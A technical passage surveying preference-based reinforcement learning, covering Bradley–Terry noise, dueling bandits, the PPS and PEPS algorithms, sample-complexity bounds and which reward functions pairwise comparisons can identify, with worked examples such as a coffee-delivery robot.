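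This second proof applies to policies that always take the same action in the same state. A policy that randomizes can produce several trajectories even when each action has only one possible result, so two such policies can violate Assumption 1. A policy that always produces the best trajectory still satisfies the assumption when compared with any other policy, because no other policy can produce a better trajectory.

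Either condition also gives two properties that some search algorithms need. Both concern the margins by which better policies beat worse ones among any three policies. *Strong stochastic transitivity* means that the margin between the best and the worst is at least as large as either of the other two margins. The *stochastic triangle inequality* means that it is no larger than their sum. Both properties hold with a linear link because the largest margin is exactly the sum of the other two, and with a fixed margin because all three equal k.

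Assumption 1 can hold with a C₀ so small that it is of little practical use. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues used a linear link that added only one percentage point to the win probability for each unit of return. In their small grid, where returns differ in steps of 1/3, a policy one step better wins 50.33% of the time. Detecting this advantage reliably would take about 90,000 comparisons, but the learner had at most eight runs for each non-final state. It did no better than the earlier methods on the grid, although it beat them in randomly generated environments.

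### Logistic noise in the three-policy example

The linear link is convenient, but the Bradley–Terry model is much more common. Xu and colleagues write that Assumption 1 also holds under the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models. This is true if the judge somehow compares whole policies by their values, but it can be false if she compares one trajectory from each policy, as in their own experiments.

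The three-policy example shows how much depends on the noise scale. For each pair of policies, the win rate is the logistic probability averaged over the possible pairs of outcomes. At c = 1, for example, policy 2 beats policy 0 with probability

0.12 × 0.378 + 0.48 × 0.620 + 0.08 × 0.269 + 0.32 × 0.498 = 0.524.

The four terms cover 0.5 against 1, 0.5 against 0.01, 0 against 1, and 0 against 0.01.

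| Noise scale c | Policy 2 beats policy 0 | Policy 2 beats policy 1 | Policy 0 beats policy 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.480 | 0.600 | 0.200 |
| 0.01 | 0.566 | 0.648 | 0.415 |
| 0.1 | 0.629 | 0.775 | 0.580 |
| 1 | 0.524 | 0.569 | 0.543 |

At c = 0.001 the cycle remains, because the judge almost never errs. At c = 1, every win rate favors the policy with the higher value. The logistic curve is nearly straight over this range of returns, so the result is close to what a linear link would give.

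The cycle disappears when the judge begins to confuse outcomes that are almost equally good. When c is small, policy 2 wins almost all the comparisons in which it gets 0.5 and policy 0 gets 0.01, which make up 48% of the total. To reach half, it needs another 2%, which can only come from the 32% of comparisons in which it gets 0 and policy 0 gets 0.01. The judge must therefore prefer 0 to 0.01 at least one time in sixteen, or at odds of 1 to 15. This happens once c exceeds 0.01/ln 15, or about 0.0037.

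By the same reasoning, policy 0 beats policy 1 only when c exceeds 0.01/ln(5/3), or about 0.0196. Between the two thresholds, policy 2 is the Condorcet winner, but Assumption 1 still fails because policy 1 beats policy 0 despite having about a tenth of the value. An algorithm that only needs the Condorcet winner could succeed here, but one that relies on the order of the other policies might not.

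But more noise isn't always better. Seeing that policy 2 beats policy 0 would take about 60 comparisons at c = 0.1 and about 1,800 at c = 1, because the judge's choices are closer to coin tosses when c is higher.

Inverting the link gives the right answer at every noise scale in the table if the learner knows the exact probabilities. At c = 0.001, the learner can't estimate them well enough in practice. The judge prefers the outcome worth 0.5 to the one worth 0.02 at odds of about 10²⁰⁸ to 1, so the learner will never see her make the opposite choice and can learn only that the gap is large compared with the noise, not how large. Comparisons with intermediate outcomes could help, since log-odds add along a chain, but this example has none between 0.02 and 0.5.

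### Winning often or earning more

The worse policy can also win more than half of its comparisons when the noise is large. Suppose one policy earns 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, while another always earns 0.1. The gamble has the higher value if p is greater than 0.1, but when c = 1, it wins more than half of its comparisons only if p is greater than 0.106. At p = 0.103, the gamble is worth more but loses slightly more often than it wins. The range of such cases widens as the noise shrinks. To win more than half the time, the gamble must have p above 0.316 at c = 0.1, and above about 0.5 when the judge makes almost no errors.

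Only a linear link avoids the problem for every possible gamble. Let h(z) be the winning margin of an item that is better by z. Suppose a gamble pays u more than a certain return with probability q and v less with probability 1 − q. The two have equal value when qu = (1 − q)v. The gamble's winning margin is q × h(u) − (1 − q) × h(v), which is zero when q × h(u) = (1 − q) × h(v). If the policy with the higher value always wins more often, both equations must have the same solution for q. Dividing one equation by the other gives h(u)/u = h(v)/v for any u and v within the range of returns, so h must be a straight line.

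In the Bradley–Terry model, h flattens as the reward gap grows, so a large win counts for little more than a moderate one. A policy whose value comes from rare large gains therefore does worse in comparisons than its value warrants. At c = 0.1, policy 2 wins 62.9% of comparisons with policy 0. Converting that overall win rate into a reward difference gives 0.053, but the true difference in value is 0.092. To get the true difference, the learner must convert the probability for each pair of trajectories before averaging.

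*Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that maximizing the Bradley–Terry win probability and maximizing the expected reward have different solutions. Maximizing the win probability here means finding a policy whose lowest win rate against any rival is as high as possible. If the only two policies are the gamble at p = 0.103 and the certain 0.1, this criterion selects the certain 0.1, although the gamble has the higher expected reward.

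Choosing the policy that wins most often against one fixed opponent has the same flaw, and the result can be much worse. At c = 0.001, policy 1 beats policy 0 80% of the time, while policy 2 beats it 48% of the time. A learner that uses policy 0 and switches to the policy with the highest win rate against it would choose policy 1, the worst of the three.

As a remedy, Colaço Carr and colleagues propose fitting a *preference margin* M(a, b), a number for each pair of items, so that the logistic function of M(a, b) matches the probability that the judge picks a. If her choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the fit is perfect, M(a, b) equals r(a) − r(b) in noise units. The average margin over the outcomes of two policies is then their difference in value. The policy with the highest value therefore has an average margin of at least zero against every rival, so it also solves the pairwise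 problem. This method in effect inverts the link, but it fits a number to each pair instead of a reward to each item.

Another remedy is to have the judge compare batches of D trajectories from each policy by their average returns. *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) studies this approach for a learner that doesn't know the link and so can't invert it. The average return of a large batch is close to the policy's value, so comparing batches is almost the same as comparing values. If returns lie between 0 and H, batch comparisons reliably favor the better policy once the difference in value exceeds a threshold of at most about H/√D, ignoring logarithmic factors. Below that threshold, the judge may pick the wrong policy most of the time.

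Even an error-free judge could resolve the three-policy cycle by comparing batch averages. With batches of two, policy 2 beats policy 0 53.8% of the time instead of 48%. With batches of four, the policy with the higher value wins more often in all three pairings. This is consistent with the earlier proof that error-free comparisons of single trajectories are insufficient, because comparing averages weighs large gains against small ones. Zhang and Ying note that people may not add up the returns of a large batch accurately and recommend keeping batches small, but halving the threshold takes about four times as many trajectories in each batch.

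## How can an algorithm find the best policy from comparisons alone?

The calculations so far assumed that the learner knew the preference probabilities and how often each policy led to each outcome. In practice it knows neither at the start, so it has to decide which behaviors to try, show pairs of them to the judge, and stop with a policy that is probably close to the best. Xu and colleagues proved the first limits on how many comparisons this takes. Their method splits the search for a policy into many small comparisons between actions.

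### Dueling bandits

The simplest version of the problem has no states. A learner has K options and can have a judge compare any two of them as often as it likes. The judge's answers about the same pair can vary, but each pair has a fixed win probability. This is the *dueling bandit* problem, which *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) surveys. The name comes from "one-armed bandit" slot machines, and researchers call the options *arms*.

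Some algorithms are designed to keep *regret* low, where regret is the total amount by which the arms they compare during learning fall short of the best arm. Others are designed only to find a good arm quickly and stop. Two arms can be too evenly matched to tell apart in a practical number of comparisons, so the second kind of algorithm has a tolerance η and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must return an arm that beats every other arm at least 1/2 − η of the time.

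An algorithm can keep a champion and test the other arms against it one by one. A challenger replaces the champion if it wins more than 1/2 + η/2 of their comparisons. With (2/η²) × ln(2K/δ) comparisons in each contest, the chance of making any harmful mistake is at most δ. For five arms, η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 1,060 comparisons per contest, or 4,240 in all.

Falahatgar, Hao and colleagues (2017) analyze this procedure in *Maxing and Ranking with Few Assumptions*. If the tests give correct results, a worse arm never replaces a better one, so the best arm can drop out only by losing to a champion that is within η of it. Without strong stochastic transitivity, that champion could still lose badly to a third arm. The assumption prevents this by requiring the best arm's margin over the champion to be at least as large as any intermediate arm's.

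The factor ln(2K/δ) arises because all the contests must be decided correctly. Falahatgar and colleagues' full algorithm, OPT-Maximize, avoids most of the extra comparisons this requires. It finds a fairly good arm, discards the arms that are not clearly better than it, and runs the champion procedure on the few that remain. It needs about K log(1/δ)/η² comparisons, and no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor. The Knockout algorithm in *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (2017) achieves the same rate by pairing arms at random and eliminating half of them in each round, but it also relies on the stochastic triangle inequality.

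### Working backwards with a simulator

There are usually far too many policies to treat each one as an arm of a dueling bandit. A problem with 20 states and 5 actions has 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, policies that pick one action in each state. Xu and colleagues' Preference-based Policy Search (PPS) instead runs one dueling bandit in each state, with the actions as its arms, so this problem needs 20 bandits with 5 arms each.

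PPS needs a simulator that can start from any state. It works as follows:

1. In each state at the last step, run a dueling bandit over the actions and keep the winner.
2. Move back one step. In each state there, play one action and then follow the policy already found until the end. Do the same for a rival action.
3. Have the judge compare the two resulting trajectories, and pass the answer to the dueling bandit, which picks the next two actions to compare.
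4. Once every state at this step has a winner, move back another step, and continue until the starting state has one too.

For the coffee robot with a noise scale of 1, PPS first learns to choose walking over hurrying in the hall and in both kinds of lounge, because walking wins 73% of the comparisons. It then works backward to the kitchen and compares "hall, then walk" with "lounge, then walk". The lounge wins 59% of the time, so PPS finds the best policy.

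PPS must find an *ε-optimal* policy, meaning one whose value is within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ. A policy's total loss is the sum of the losses from each step, even though an error at one step could affect everything that follows. Suppose the robot has wrongly learned to take the hall and hurry, which has a value of 1, when the best policy has a value of 2.2. Correcting only the first action gives "lounge, then hurry", with a value of 1.2, so the first step accounts for a loss of 0.2. Correcting the second action as well raises the value to 2.2, so the second step accounts for a loss of 1. Together these make up the total loss of 1.2.

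The same calculation works for any number of steps H. We can turn the learned policy into the best policy by replacing its actions one step at a time, starting from the first. Each replacement changes the action at a single step, and the learned policy still controls every later step. PPS tested this same choice in its duels. If each chosen action is within ε/H of the best available at that point, each replacement gains at most ε/H, and all H together gain at most ε.

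The duels measure winning margins rather than values, so Xu and colleagues relate the two through their Assumption 1, that a better policy's winning margin is at least C₀ times its lead in value. A tolerance of η = C₀ε/H in each duel then keeps the loss in value below ε/H. PPS also allows each of the S states a failure probability of δ/S, so the chance of any failure is at most δ.

If Assumption 1 fails, more comparisons don't help. For example, if a trip through the crowded lounge is worth −10, the hall is the better route, but the lounge still wins 58.5% of the comparisons at a noise scale of 1. PPS would therefore choose the lounge, and more comparisons would increase its confidence in that choice. The hall wins more than half of the comparisons only when the noise scale is about 2 or more.

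### Exploring without a simulator

A real robot can't choose to start in the crowded lounge. It has to set out from the kitchen and keep choosing the lounge until a day when the lounge is crowded. Xu and colleagues' second algorithm, Preference-based Exploration and Policy Search (PEPS), adds a way to reach each state.

Like PPS, PEPS starts with the states at the last step and works backwards. For each state, it gives an artificial reward of 1 for arriving there and 0 for everything else. The learner can see which state it is in, so it can calculate this reward without the judge. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm uses the reward to learn to reach the state. On each arrival, PEPS plays one of the two actions under test, then follows the policy already found for the later steps. After two arrivals, it has a pair of trajectories for the judge to compare.

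Some states may be almost impossible to reach, but they hardly affect a policy's value. Values lie between 0 and 1, so if no policy reaches a state with probability above ε/(2S), a bad choice there lowers the value by at most ε/(2S). Bad choices in all such states together lower it by at most ε/2. The remaining ε/2 of allowed error covers mistakes in the duels.

PEPS comes in two versions. The fixed-accuracy version ends each duel once it reaches a set tolerance. This saves comparisons, but rarely visited states need many runs to reach the same tolerance as common ones. The open-ended version uses every visit to a state for a duel until its allotted runs are finished. Its choices are therefore less accurate in rare states than in common ones, which is acceptable because an error in a rare state reduces the average reward less.

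The table gives the proven bounds without constants or logarithmic factors. A step is one action in the environment.

| Method | Comparisons | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPS, with a simulator | H²SA/ε² | H³SA/ε² |
| PEPS, fixed-accuracy | H²SA/ε² | H³S²A/ε³ + H³S⁴A/ε |
| PEPS, open-ended | HS²A/ε² | H²S²A/ε² + H³S⁴A/ε |
| Lower bound without a simulator | SA/ε² | HSA/ε² |

In every row, halving ε takes at least four times as many comparisons. Doubling the number of actions A doubles the comparisons, because each duel has twice as many arms. Doubling the number of states S doubles the comparisons for PPS and fixed-accuracy PEPS but quadruples them for open-ended PEPS. A longer task needs more comparisons because the error allowance per step shrinks and because it usually has more states.

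Fixed-accuracy PEPS uses H² times as many comparisons as the lower bound. Xu and colleagues note that its number of comparisons matches the number of runs in the best comparable bound they knew for learning from numerical rewards. Open-ended PEPS comes closer to the lower bound on steps. It exceeds that bound by a factor of HS if ε is small enough for the first term to dominate.

But ε may have to be very small for that. The term H³S⁴A/ε comes from learning to reach the states. With 20 states and 5 steps, it is the larger term, even without its logarithmic factors, unless ε is below about 0.05 in the fixed-accuracy version and 0.0005 in the open-ended version. For problems of this size, exploration could therefore take far more steps than the duels.

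The table also omits C₀, although the number of comparisons scales as 1/C₀². If each unit of value adds 1 percentage point to the winning margin instead of 10, the learner needs 100 times as many comparisons. The fixed-accuracy results use the dueling bandit algorithm OPT-Maximize and assume strong stochastic transitivity. The open-ended result uses Beat-the-Mean, which works without a preset tolerance, and assumes the stochastic triangle inequality as well.

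### An earlier rival: dueling posterior sampling

Before PEPS, *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method that learns a reward for every action in every state. Dueling posterior sampling (DPS) keeps two probability distributions, one over how the environment responds to actions and one over the hidden rewards. In each round, it draws an environment and a set of rewards from these distributions, calculates the best policy for them, and then repeats the process to get a second policy. The judge compares one trajectory from each policy, and DPS updates both distributions. The policies explore at first because the draws differ widely while DPS is uncertain, and both approach the best policy as it becomes more certain.

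The hard part is *credit assignment*, or working out which actions made one trajectory better than another. DPS counts how often each trajectory took each action in each state, subtracts one set of counts from the other, and uses the difference in a linear regression to estimate rewards. If the judge prefers a walk through an empty lounge to a walk through the hall, the regression raises the estimated rewards for choosing the lounge and for walking there, and lowers those for the hall. DPS needs comparisons with other trajectories to separate the reward for choosing the lounge from the reward for walking in it.

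For a linear link, Novoseller and colleagues prove that the expected regret after T steps grows at a rate of S√(2AT log A), so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. This rate holds only in the limit, and Xu and colleagues object that the time before it applies could be exponential in H. They also object that DPS is slow to run unless the problem has only a few states.

In simulations, DPS performed nearly as well as a similar algorithm that could see the numerical rewards. The RiverSwim test has a small reward that is easy to find and a larger one that takes persistence to reach. Most versions of DPS did best there with logistic noise at c = 1, and worse when the judge was nearly error-free at c = 0.001. Novoseller and colleagues explain that less noisy preferences make the small reward harder to escape. This fits the earlier argument that nearly error-free choices reveal little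 about the sizes of the gaps.

### Tests on a grid and a random problem

Xu and colleagues compared PEPS with DPS and every-visit preference Monte Carlo (EPMC) on two problems. EPMC is an older method that uses preferences to estimate how good each action is and explores by sometimes acting at random. In the first problem, the learner moves right or down across a 4 × 4 grid from one corner to the opposite one, and three randomly chosen squares each give a reward of 1/3. The second problem has 20 states, four at each of five steps, with random rewards and transitions. They simulated the judge using the logistic link with c = 0.001 or c = 1, and repeated each test 32 times.

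In the random problem, PEPS beat the other two methods by more than two standard deviations. In the grid at c = 1, the results of all three methods varied widely. At c = 0.001, PEPS almost always found the exact optimal policy.

Nearly error-free labels helped in the grid because its transitions are deterministic. The learner therefore needs only the order of the returns, and with such labels one comparison usually shows which of two unequal trajectories is better. At c = 1, detecting a lead of 1/3 reliably takes about 150 comparisons, but the largest budget allowed only about four per state. Xu and colleagues don't give this explanation, but it follows from their proof about deterministic transitions.

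Chance matters more in the random problem, but less than the name suggests. Its transition probabilities come from a distribution that tends to give one next state most of the probability. With four possible next states, taking the same action twice from the same state would lead to the same next state about 79% of the time. The problem is therefore a fairly mild test of what happens when a policy can lead to several outcomes.

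The comparison also favored PEPS in two ways. Xu and colleagues tuned PEPS but ran DPS with default settings, and they judged every method by its final policy, although DPS and EPMC aim for low regret during learning. They suggest that DPS and EPMC explored almost at random because both methods need good value estimates to explore well. The results are consistent with this explanation, but they don't separate the effect of exploration from that of tuning. The experiments also don't test the proven bounds, because they used a simplified PEPS with a different exploration algorithm and a fixed budget.

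### Fitting a reward instead of counting wins

Later work mostly returned to estimating the hidden reward. In *Dueling RL*, Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021) assume that the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model and that a trajectory's return is a weighted sum of d known features. For a delivery robot, these might be the time taken, the coffee spilled and the number of collisions. The features can describe the whole trajectory, so the return doesn't have to be a sum of rewards for each step.

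In each round, the algorithm finds the weights that best fit the judge's choices so far and discards any policy that is clearly worse than another, given the remaining uncertainty. From the policies left, it runs the two whose difference in features is the least certain. With known transitions, the total regret over T rounds grows roughly like d√T, regardless of the number of states, so bringing the average loss down to ε takes about d²/ε² rounds. If the algorithm must also learn the transitions, the bound gains terms that grow with the number of states and actions.

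The bound loosens when differences in return are large, because the logistic curve flattens there and the bound's constants grow. The algorithm must also search among more than exponentially many policies, since a policy can depend on everything that has happened so far. The guarantee therefore limits how much data the learner needs, but not how much computation.

Wang and colleagues showed that a learner can often use an existing reinforcement learning algorithm instead of a specially designed one. As described earlier, their method inverts the link and gives the result to the algorithm as a reward. To avoid consulting the judge about every trajectory, the method keeps a set of all the reward functions that fit the judge's answers so far. When the algorithm needs the reward of a new trajectory, the method checks whether the functions in the set give roughly the same value. If they do, it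 returns that value. Otherwise it has the judge compare the trajectory repeatedly with a fixed one, then removes the functions that don't fit the answers.

The number of comparisons therefore depends on how hard the reward is to learn, not on how many runs the learning algorithm uses. For a problem with S states and A actions, and a judge who compares single actions in their states, the method needs about H³SA/ε² runs, the same number the underlying algorithm would need with visible rewards. It also needs about H²S²A²/(α²ε²) comparisons, where α is the lowest slope of the link.

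These figures are hard to compare with those for PEPS, because Wang and colleagues let each step earn up to 1, while Xu and colleagues limit the value of the whole task to 1. The two approaches differ more in their assumptions. Wang and colleagues need to know the link, but they don't need the better policy to win more often. In the example with a trip worth −10, inverting the link would lead the robot to the hall, whereas PPS would choose the lounge. Dropping the requirement that the better policy win more often brings the factor 1/α² into their figures.

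### When the judge sees only whole trajectories

Rating or comparing complete trajectories makes credit assignment harder, since the learner never sees which step earned the reward. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study how much this hinders learning when there are too many states to treat each one separately. Their answer depends on a number called the *coverability coefficient*. It is small if, at each step, some fixed distribution over state-action pairs gives reasonable weight to every pair that any policy is likely to visit. With S states and A actions, it is at most SA and can be far smaller.

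If the learner sees only the total reward of each run, the algorithm needs about C × d × H³/ε² runs, where C is the coverability coefficient and d measures the complexity of the functions it uses to represent rewards and values. Under the Bradley–Terry model, comparisons of whole runs give the same rate, apart from logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the noise scale. For each comparison, the algorithm follows its current policy for part of a run, switches to a fixed reference policy, and has the judge compare that run with one that uses only the reference policy.

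The algorithm fits rewards and values together. Chen and colleagues show that fitting the reward first and then planning with it can fail. With a wrong reward estimate, the learner can keep going to places where it gets no information that would correct the estimate, so in the worst case no amount of data is enough.

They also construct two-step problems that are much harder to learn when only the total reward is visible, even though the learner knows all the transitions. When the learner sees a separate reward for each step, existing algorithms need about d²/ε² runs, where d is now the number of reward parameters. When it sees only the total, any algorithm needs a number of runs exponential in d to get within 0.1 of the best value. Chen and colleagues describe preferences as weaker feedback than total rewards, so comparing whole trajectories is unlikely to avoid the problem.

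This doesn't contradict Pacchiano and colleagues' result, which assumes that the total return is linear in known features. In the hard problems, each step's reward passes through a nonlinear function before the rewards are added, so it is much harder to work out how much each step contributed to the total. The learner doesn't have to work this out when a judge can assess single steps, as in Wang and colleagues' bound for S states and A actions.

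## What do Bradley–Terry probabilities reveal about the reward, and what do they leave open?

If a judge follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly and answers as many questions as the learner likes, the learner knows the exact preference probability for every pair it asks about. Several reward functions can still fit these probabilities, because each probability depends only on the difference between two returns. The choice of pairs mostly determines whether the learner can still find the best policy.

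### When ambiguity is harmless

Skalse and colleagues provide a test of whether data are sufficient for a given purpose. The learner can't distinguish the true reward function from any other that would produce the same data, so it might end up with any of them. This ambiguity is harmless if they all give the same result for that purpose. If the purpose is to find the best policy, they must all have the same optimal policies. In symbols, if f(R) is the data that reward function R produces and g(R) is what the learner needs to calculate from R, the data are sufficient when f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

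In the safe-or-risky example, error-free comparisons fail this test, while Bradley–Terry comparisons with a known noise scale pass it.

A learned reward function can pass this test and still assign the wrong reward to every step. It can also pass for one purpose and fail for another, such as use in a different environment.

### Comparing segments of every length

A *transition* consists of a state, an action and the state it leads to. Theorem 3.8 of Skalse and colleagues assumes that a judge compares all possible segments, of any length, and that the noise scale and discount factor are known. Her preference probabilities then determine the reward of every transition that can occur. They don't determine the rewards of impossible transitions, but those rewards can't affect the value of any policy.

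The proof needs one comparison for each transition. The judge compares a segment containing only that transition with an empty segment, which has a return of 0. If P is the probability that she prefers the one-step segment, then

R(s, a, s′) = c × log(P/(1 − P)).

For the coffee robot with c = 1, the judge prefers walking on from the hall over an empty segment 88% of the time, so walking on has a reward of 2. She prefers walking through a crowded lounge over an empty segment only 12% of the time, so walking through the lounge has a reward of −2.

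Whether a person prefers some behavior to an empty segment is an odd question, and the proof requires her to value the empty segment at exactly 0. The learner can instead ask her to compare a segment with a longer version of itself. The rewards of the shared part cancel, so the log-odds of her preferring the longer version give the reward of the extra step, discounted if later rewards count for less. Either way, the method needs comparisons between segments of different lengths.

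### Comparing complete runs

Now suppose the judge compares only complete trajectories from the start. As before, comparing every trajectory with one fixed trajectory reveals all the returns up to a common constant, but not always how much each step contributed. These comparisons leave open only the rewards of transitions that can't be reached from the start and a kind of change to the reward called *potential shaping* (Theorem 3.9).

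To shape a reward function, give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, with a potential of 0 for any state where the task ends. Then change the reward of every transition to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, or 1 if there is no discounting. Each step gains the potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves.

The table gives an example on a chain of three states without discounting. The potentials are 3 for the start, 5 for the middle and 0 for the end.

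| Step | Original reward | Added by shaping | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to middle | 1 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 3 |
| Middle to end | 2 | 0 − 5 = −5 | −3 |
| Whole run | 3 | −3 | 0 |

The first step adds the middle state's potential of 5 and the second step subtracts it, so only the potential of the start affects the total. This also holds with discounting. If γ = 0.9, the first step adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the second step subtracts 5, which is discounted to 4.5 because it comes one step later. In a longer run, the potentials of all the intermediate states cancel in the same way. If the run never ends, discounting shrinks the contribution of the latest potential towards zero.

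If there were another route from the start to the end, its return would also fall by 3. In general, shaping lowers the return of every trajectory from state s by Φ(s). It therefore lowers the value of every policy from s by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Skalse and colleagues credit this result to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. Shaping also preserves the whole ranking of policies, which is more than the test requires. This is useful because practical learning algorithms often stop at a policy that is good but not optimal.

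If a task has several starting states, Theorem 3.9 allows only potentials that have the same value at all of them. Otherwise, the change in reward would alter the preference probabilities between runs that start in different states.

For the coffee robot, suppose the learner gives the crowded lounge a potential of −2 and every other state a potential of 0. Entering the crowded lounge then earns −1 instead of 1, and walking through it earns 0 instead of −2, so a complete run still earns −1. The learner can't determine from complete runs alone whether the judge dislikes entering a crowded lounge or walking through it. It can choose a route without this information, but someone who inspected the learned rewards step by step could easily draw the wrong conclusion about what the judge dislikes.

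### A constant for each prompt

Judges of language models usually compare responses to the same prompt. Adding any number g(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x then leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. The best response to each prompt also stays the same. The policy doesn't affect which prompts arrive, so every policy's average reward changes by the same amount, the average of g(x), and the best policy doesn't change.

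*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives an example in which an owner can keep or replace an engine. The engine's mileage, low or high, serves as the prompt. At low mileage, keeping the engine earns 1 and replacing it earns −0.5. At high mileage, the rewards are 0.2 and −0.5. A second reward function lowers both low-mileage rewards by 0.76 and raises both high-mileage rewards by 0.10. It gives the same preference probabilities, and keeping the engine is still the better action at either mileage.

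Rawat treats each decision separately, but if an action affects which state comes next, the constants can change which policy looks best. Suppose that keeping an engine always leads to high mileage and replacing it always leads to low mileage. With the true rewards, an owner who replaces the engine every second period earns an average of 0.25 per period, against 0.2 for one who never replaces it. With the second reward function, the averages are about −0.08 and 0.30, so the learner would never replace the engine. Long conversations with a language model could have the same problem, because each reply influences what the user writes next.

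### The noise scale

A learner that only maximizes expected reward doesn't need the noise scale c if it is the same for every pair. The scale does matter if the learner has to weigh the reward against something else, such as the KL penalty in language model training. The probabilities can't determine the scale, because doubling c and all the rewards leaves every probability unchanged.

The scale also matters if it can differ from pair to pair. In the safe-or-risky example with c = 5, suppose the learner wrongly puts the win at 9 instead of 11. It must then lower c to about 4.1 to fit the comparisons between the win and the safe outcome. If all pairs share that scale, the learner must also put the loss at about −8.2 instead of −10, so the risky action still looks better. But if each pair can have its own scale, the learner can leave the loss at −10, and the safe action looks better.

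*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves this in general. The paper lets the judge's attention vary from pair to pair, which has the same effect as a varying noise scale. Any reward function that puts each compared pair in the right order then fits the data, so the learner gets only ordinal information, even though the judge makes errors and her choice frequencies are known exactly. If the judge can also favour one item in a pair for reasons unrelated to reward, any reward function fits, including one that reverses the order. A larger reward model or more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help. The learner would need independent information about the judge's attention.

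### A constant for each step

Many datasets contain only comparisons between segments of equal length. Adding a number b to the reward of every step then adds the same total to both segments, so the preference probabilities don't change. Knox and colleagues show that adding such a number can reverse the purpose of a task.

Their example is a grid in which the agent earns −1 for each step until it reaches a goal, where the task ends. The best policy is to take the shortest route. If b = 2, each step earns +1 instead. The preference probabilities for equal-length segments stay the same, but the agent now earns more the longer it stays away from the goal, so the best policy is never to reach it.

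This is consistent with Theorem 3.8, by which segment comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition, because the theorem also uses segments of different lengths. Comparing those segments distinguishes the two reward functions. The next table gives the probabilities for c = 1 without discounting.

| Comparison | First preferred, at −1 per step | First preferred, at +1 per step |
|---|---|---|
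| 2 steps against 2 steps | 50% | 50% |
| 1 step against 2 steps | 73% | 27% |
| Reaching the goal in 4 steps against 6 steps | 88% | 12% |

The last row shows that complete runs also reveal the constant if they differ in length. If every run has the same number of steps, the constant stays unknown, but it changes every return by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which policy is best.

The constant is also harmless in a task that never ends and discounts later rewards, because it adds the same b/(1 − γ) to every return. This is potential shaping with a potential of −b/(1 − γ) in every state. The same shaping isn't possible on the grid, because the goal ends the task and so must have a potential of 0.

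Knox and colleagues suggest that this problem may partly explain why researchers often make every run of a task the same length. In their experiments on grids where runs could end early, the standard method of learning from summed rewards did extremely badly with both simulated and human preferences unless they corrected for the constant.

Comparisons of complete runs with different lengths could supply the missing information. Skalse and colleagues prove that two kinds of data together rule out more reward functions than either does alone, provided that each rules out some that the other allows.

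### The discount factor

Theorems 3.8 and 3.9 assume the discount factor is known. If it is unknown, comparisons of single steps can't identify it, because a one-step segment has no later rewards to discount. Knox and colleagues point out that the choice of discount factor is then arbitrary, even though it often changes the best policy.

For example, suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 immediately, or take nothing now and get 2 at the next step. Waiting is worth 1.8 if γ = 0.9 but 0.8 if γ = 0.4, so the best choice depends on γ. A judge who compares single steps would give the same answers in both cases. If she compares the complete two-step plans, with c = 1, she prefers waiting 69% of the time if γ = 0.9 and 45% of the time if γ = 0.4. Once the learner knows the rewards of the single steps, it can calculate γ from this one probability.

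Knox and colleagues note that the best-known uses of preference learning, in language models, treat each response as a single step. If the task ends with that response, the discount factor has no effect on the best policy. It matters if the model has to plan over several turns of a conversation but judges compare only one reply at a time.

### Unconnected comparisons

So far the judge has compared every pair of a certain kind, but real datasets contain only some of those pairs. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that fitting a correct Bradley–Terry model to unlimited data recovers the true preference probabilities for the pairs in the data. For any other pair, the learner has to add up reward differences along a chain of comparisons linking the two items, and the data may not contain such a chain.

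Suppose a judge compares two poems with each other and two computer programs with each other, but never a poem with a program. She prefers poem A to poem B 73% of the time and program A to program B 88% of the time. With c = 1, both rows of the following table fit these probabilities.

| | Poem A | Poem B | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One possible reward function | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
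| Another | 11 | 10 | 2 | 0 |

The best item is program A in the first row and poem A in the second. In general, we can draw a point for each item and a line between every two items that the judge compares. The drawing is *connected* if the lines lead from any point to any other. If it isn't, the learner can add a different constant to the rewards in each separate group without changing the probabilities of the judge's choices. Here, comparing one poem with one program would be enough to connect the drawing. If the judge picked poem B and program B equally often, their rewards would be equal and the first row would be right.

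Kaufmann and colleagues state a stricter condition for data from a fixed set of items: you can get from any item to any other by repeatedly moving from a winner to an item it beat. Under the Bradley–Terry model, with unlimited data, each item in a compared pair beats the other at least once, so a connected drawing always meets this condition. With limited data, it may not. How well the items are connected also affects how quickly the estimates improve.

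The unknown constant between groups can change the best policy only if the available policies differ in how often they lead to each group. If a user asks for a poem, the learner only has to choose between poems, so the constant doesn't matter. It also cancels when chance decides whether the result is a poem or a program, as long as every available policy produces a poem equally often. When judges only compare responses to the same prompt, each prompt is a separate group, and its constant doesn't affect the best policy either.

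A neural reward model assigns a number to every poem and every program, even if no one has compared poems with programs. It may have learned from both groups that clear writing is better, for instance, and applied this across them. But Kaufmann and colleagues warn that if no one has compared the two groups, the model's comparisons between them have no basis in the data.

### Moving to a new environment

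A reward function that gives the best policy in one environment may be useless in another, even if the environments differ only in how likely each outcome of an action is. Skalse and colleagues show this in Theorem 4.2 for data that reveal only the expected reward of each action, averaged over the states it might lead to. Such data include an expert's choices of action and the answers of a judge who compares actions by their expected reward, without seeing where they led.

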